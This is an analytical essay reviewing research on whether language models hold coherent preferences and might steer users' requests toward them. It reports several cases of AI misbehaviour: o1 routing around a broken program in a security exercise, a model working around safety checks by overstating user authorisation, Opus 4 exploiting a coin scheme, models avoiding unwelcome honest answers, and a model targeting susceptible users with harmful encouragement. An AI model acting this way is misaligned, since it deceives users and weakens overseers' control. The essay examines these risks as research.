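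*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, an essay by Yudkowsky, argues that training already works against producing an easygoing superintelligence, one with preferences too mild for it to bother influencing people. It cites a security exercise in which OpenAI's o1 model had to retrieve hidden text from another program. The program wouldn't start, so the model tried to repair it, failed, and then launched a fresh copy with a command that printed the text. Yudkowsky connects this persistence to o1's training, which rewarded it for answering difficult questions. The example shows a model finding an unplanned route to the goal of an exercise, but it doesn't show that the model had a goal of its own.

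Others think alien preferences might be manageable. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* compares AIs that have them to image-recognition systems, which make mistakes no human would make but can still be reliable enough to use. The paper is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that strange motivations could be safe, but agrees with them that having to rely on such motivations in systems smarter than people is alarming.

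### What current models choose

The argument's first step, that the system ranks outcomes, has the most evidence behind it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property, and asked which they preferred. They then looked for a set of values that would predict the answers:

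P(prefers x to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average value to the model, σ is how much that value varies between answers, and Φ (the cumulative normal distribution) converts the result into a probability. If one set of values predicts most of the model's choices, its preferences are coherent.

Larger models were more coherent. A model that answered at random would contradict itself in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, by preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. The largest models did so less than 1 per cent of the time. When they answered open questions, they picked their highest-valued option in more than 60 per cent of cases.

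Some of the values were disturbing. OpenAI's GPT-4o made choices that implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models also put less value on futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed, although Mazeika and colleagues stress that this doesn't show that current models resist changes to their values.

These were answers to hypothetical questions, mostly about the state of the world. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing actual requests by making 20 models do the tasks they chose. In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job. Across jobs matched for output length, they usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious jobs, such as converting temperatures, than for creative ones, such as writing crossword clues. This gap was wider in more capable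 models.

In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. They preferred explaining concepts and solving technical problems to recommending products or making ethical judgements. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, choosing them over otherwise similar questions only about one time in seven. If an assistant could act on this aversion in ordinary conversation, it would have a reason to steer people away from asking about a failing business plan or a bad manuscript, where they may most need an honest answer.

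Wang and colleagues let models write whatever they wanted, and 84 per cent of the resulting essays were contemplative. They then created questions that would elicit similar writing, and almost all the models preferred these to every other category. Wang and colleagues call this a preference for "leisure" and argue that training doesn't obviously explain it, since companies train models to be useful. But an automated process wrote the leisure questions, and members of the public wrote the rest. Models in the study also preferred well-written questions, so style may explain part of the result.

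Other evidence suggests that these preferences depend on the situation. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) notes that the preferences a model displays depend on the character it is playing. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers in preference tests with their behaviour in strategic games. The models favoured their own payoff more in the games than the tests had predicted. Some tendencies did carry over between games, since behaviour in one game predicted behaviour in another better than the tests did. According to *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), several models made coherent economic choices but were swayed by irrelevant details such as an option's position in a list.

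Developers also measure models' preferences, partly in case satisfying them matters to the models' welfare. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview choose between pairs drawn from 3,600 invented tasks. According to *Task Preferences*, the best predictors of its choices were how helpful, harmless and difficult a task was. Mythos Preview was also the first of the models compared to show a significant preference for tasks that gave it more autonomy.

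AI models' preferences can change from one release to the next. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 liked creative and narrative tasks more than Opus 4.8 did, and that Sonnet 5, unlike earlier models, showed no aversion to tasks presented coldly or with contempt. An agent that kept its goals across versions would have to have more stable preferences than these models.

Models' self-reports are weaker evidence of their preferences than their choices are. In welfare interviews, Mythos 5.1 most often raised the concern that its self-reports might be invalid, and it often noted that it might answer positively only because of its training. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, says that Opus 4.7 answers questions about its welfare as if it had been trained to answer them. Behavioural tests can be ambiguous too. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) let Claude models earn coins by visiting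 certain rooms. Sonnet 3.7 maximised its coins without apparent hesitation, while Opus 4 found a way to exploit the payments and in one run barred itself from further visits. The paper calls its findings a proof of concept and acknowledges that the models may simply have been choosing between actions that paid more and less.

None of these studies tests the last step of the argument, that a model will act to bring about the requests it prefers. Choosing between two offered tasks is very different from getting people to offer the preferred one. The closest evidence is *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), which finds that language models favour some sources, such as particular news outlets, when they select information for users. This could affect what users later ask for, but the paper doesn't show that models select sources for that purpose.

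Researchers could test the last step directly. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* identified a pattern inside two models that predicts which task they will choose, and changing that pattern strongly affected the choice. Researchers could use this pattern to make one copy of an assistant prefer explaining ideas and another prefer sorting lists, then randomly assign people to use one or the other for a month. If people's requests drifted towards what their assistant preferred, the preference must have influenced the requests, though researchers would still have to rule out simpler causes, such as each assistant doing its favourite job better.

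### Reasons to doubt the extrapolation

Future systems may not have goals that would motivate them to manipulate people. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) provides the best evidence for this doubt. Zhou and Ackerman offered models outcomes that the models had said they valued, as rewards for producing better essays, translations and other writing. The models' preferences were coherent, but Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherence is not evidence that a preference works as an incentive or affects behaviour elsewhere. If a model won't write a better essay to get an outcome it says it values, it seems unlikely to manipulate somebody to get it.

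A defender of the argument can reply that current models may be a poor guide, because preferences become stronger and more coherent as models become more capable. But nobody has shown that these preferences also become better incentives.

Yudkowsky's version is easier to defend, because it requires only that a system want to complete its tasks. When Anthropic monitored its own use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety checks in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the monitored outputs, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. According to Anthropic, the model was trying to complete the user's task rather than pursue an independent goal, and the company found no long-term strategic deception. This is evidence against hidden aims in current models. It is also slight evidence for the kind of determination to finish a task that could lead a system to prefer easier instructions.

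Even an agent with unusual preferences might have no need to influence anyone if it could satisfy them with few resources. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that the danger comes less from such preferences themselves than from developers, who may create conditions in which getting around human control is the best way to satisfy them. Developers could instead give a model that likes writing contemplative essays time to write them. It would then have less reason to evade control, just as people with enough to eat have less reason to steal food. This works only for preferences that a small concession can satisfy, which excludes wanting *every* request to be of one kind or wanting to avoid retraining.

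People may also be hard to change. Greater intelligence doesn't guarantee control over someone's tastes. For example, parents often can't get a five-year-old to like spinach. People's wants also depend on their bodies, families and habits. Replacing people's feeds on real platforms has changed their political attitudes little or not at all. Users notice some influence and resist it, for example by ignoring videos they would enjoy.

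But influencing what people ask for may be much easier than influencing what they like. Parents who can't make a child like spinach can still decide which foods she knows about and which shops she passes. An agent could also target only the people who were easiest to influence, as a language model did in simulated conversations when only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement.

Persuasion may also have diminishing returns. In the two-item example, raising the chance of a change per showing from 0.1 to 0.5 adds 2.7 clicks over 20 steps, but raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds only 0.4, because the system gains nothing by changing the same taste twice. In the persuasion trials, AI systems seemed to be more persuasive than debaters because the systems supplied more information. People can take in only so much, so a superintelligence might be only slightly more persuasive than a good current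 system.

This is a strong reason to doubt claims of unlimited mind control, but a weaker reason to expect no influence, because in the example most of the gain comes well before the limit. The limits on persuasion through text also don't apply to an agent that changes people's options.

Competition might also protect people. Someone who suspected that an assistant had left out an option could ask a rival system, whose maker would have a commercial reason to expose the omission. But this depends on rivals having different biases. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* finds that where models have strong preferences over sources, their rankings are strongly correlated. Wang and colleagues found similarly high agreement between models over types of question (a typical correlation of 0.79), though less over occupational tasks (0.5 to 0.6). If every assistant avoided unwelcome truths,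 a second opinion would often repeat the omission, so rivals would be more useful against a preference that only one assistant had.

The last objection is that recommenders are a poor guide to how a superintelligent agent would behave. A recommender has a narrow set of actions and a target that its designers specified, and it can learn strategies for influencing people only from its training data. In the 2021 forum thread, SamClarke doubted that any machine-learning model then in use had goals. If recommenders don't have preferences, then even proof that they had changed people to raise engagement would not show that a superintelligent agent would change people for its own ends.

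This objection is right about what studies of feeds can prove, but it also applies to reassuring results. Small effects from reordering posts on X or Facebook are weak evidence that people would be safe from a system that could talk to them, plan ahead and change the options they have. The case against a superintelligent agent depends mostly on whether it would have lasting goals and act on them outside tests where researchers offer it a choice. Experiments on agents could examine that directly.
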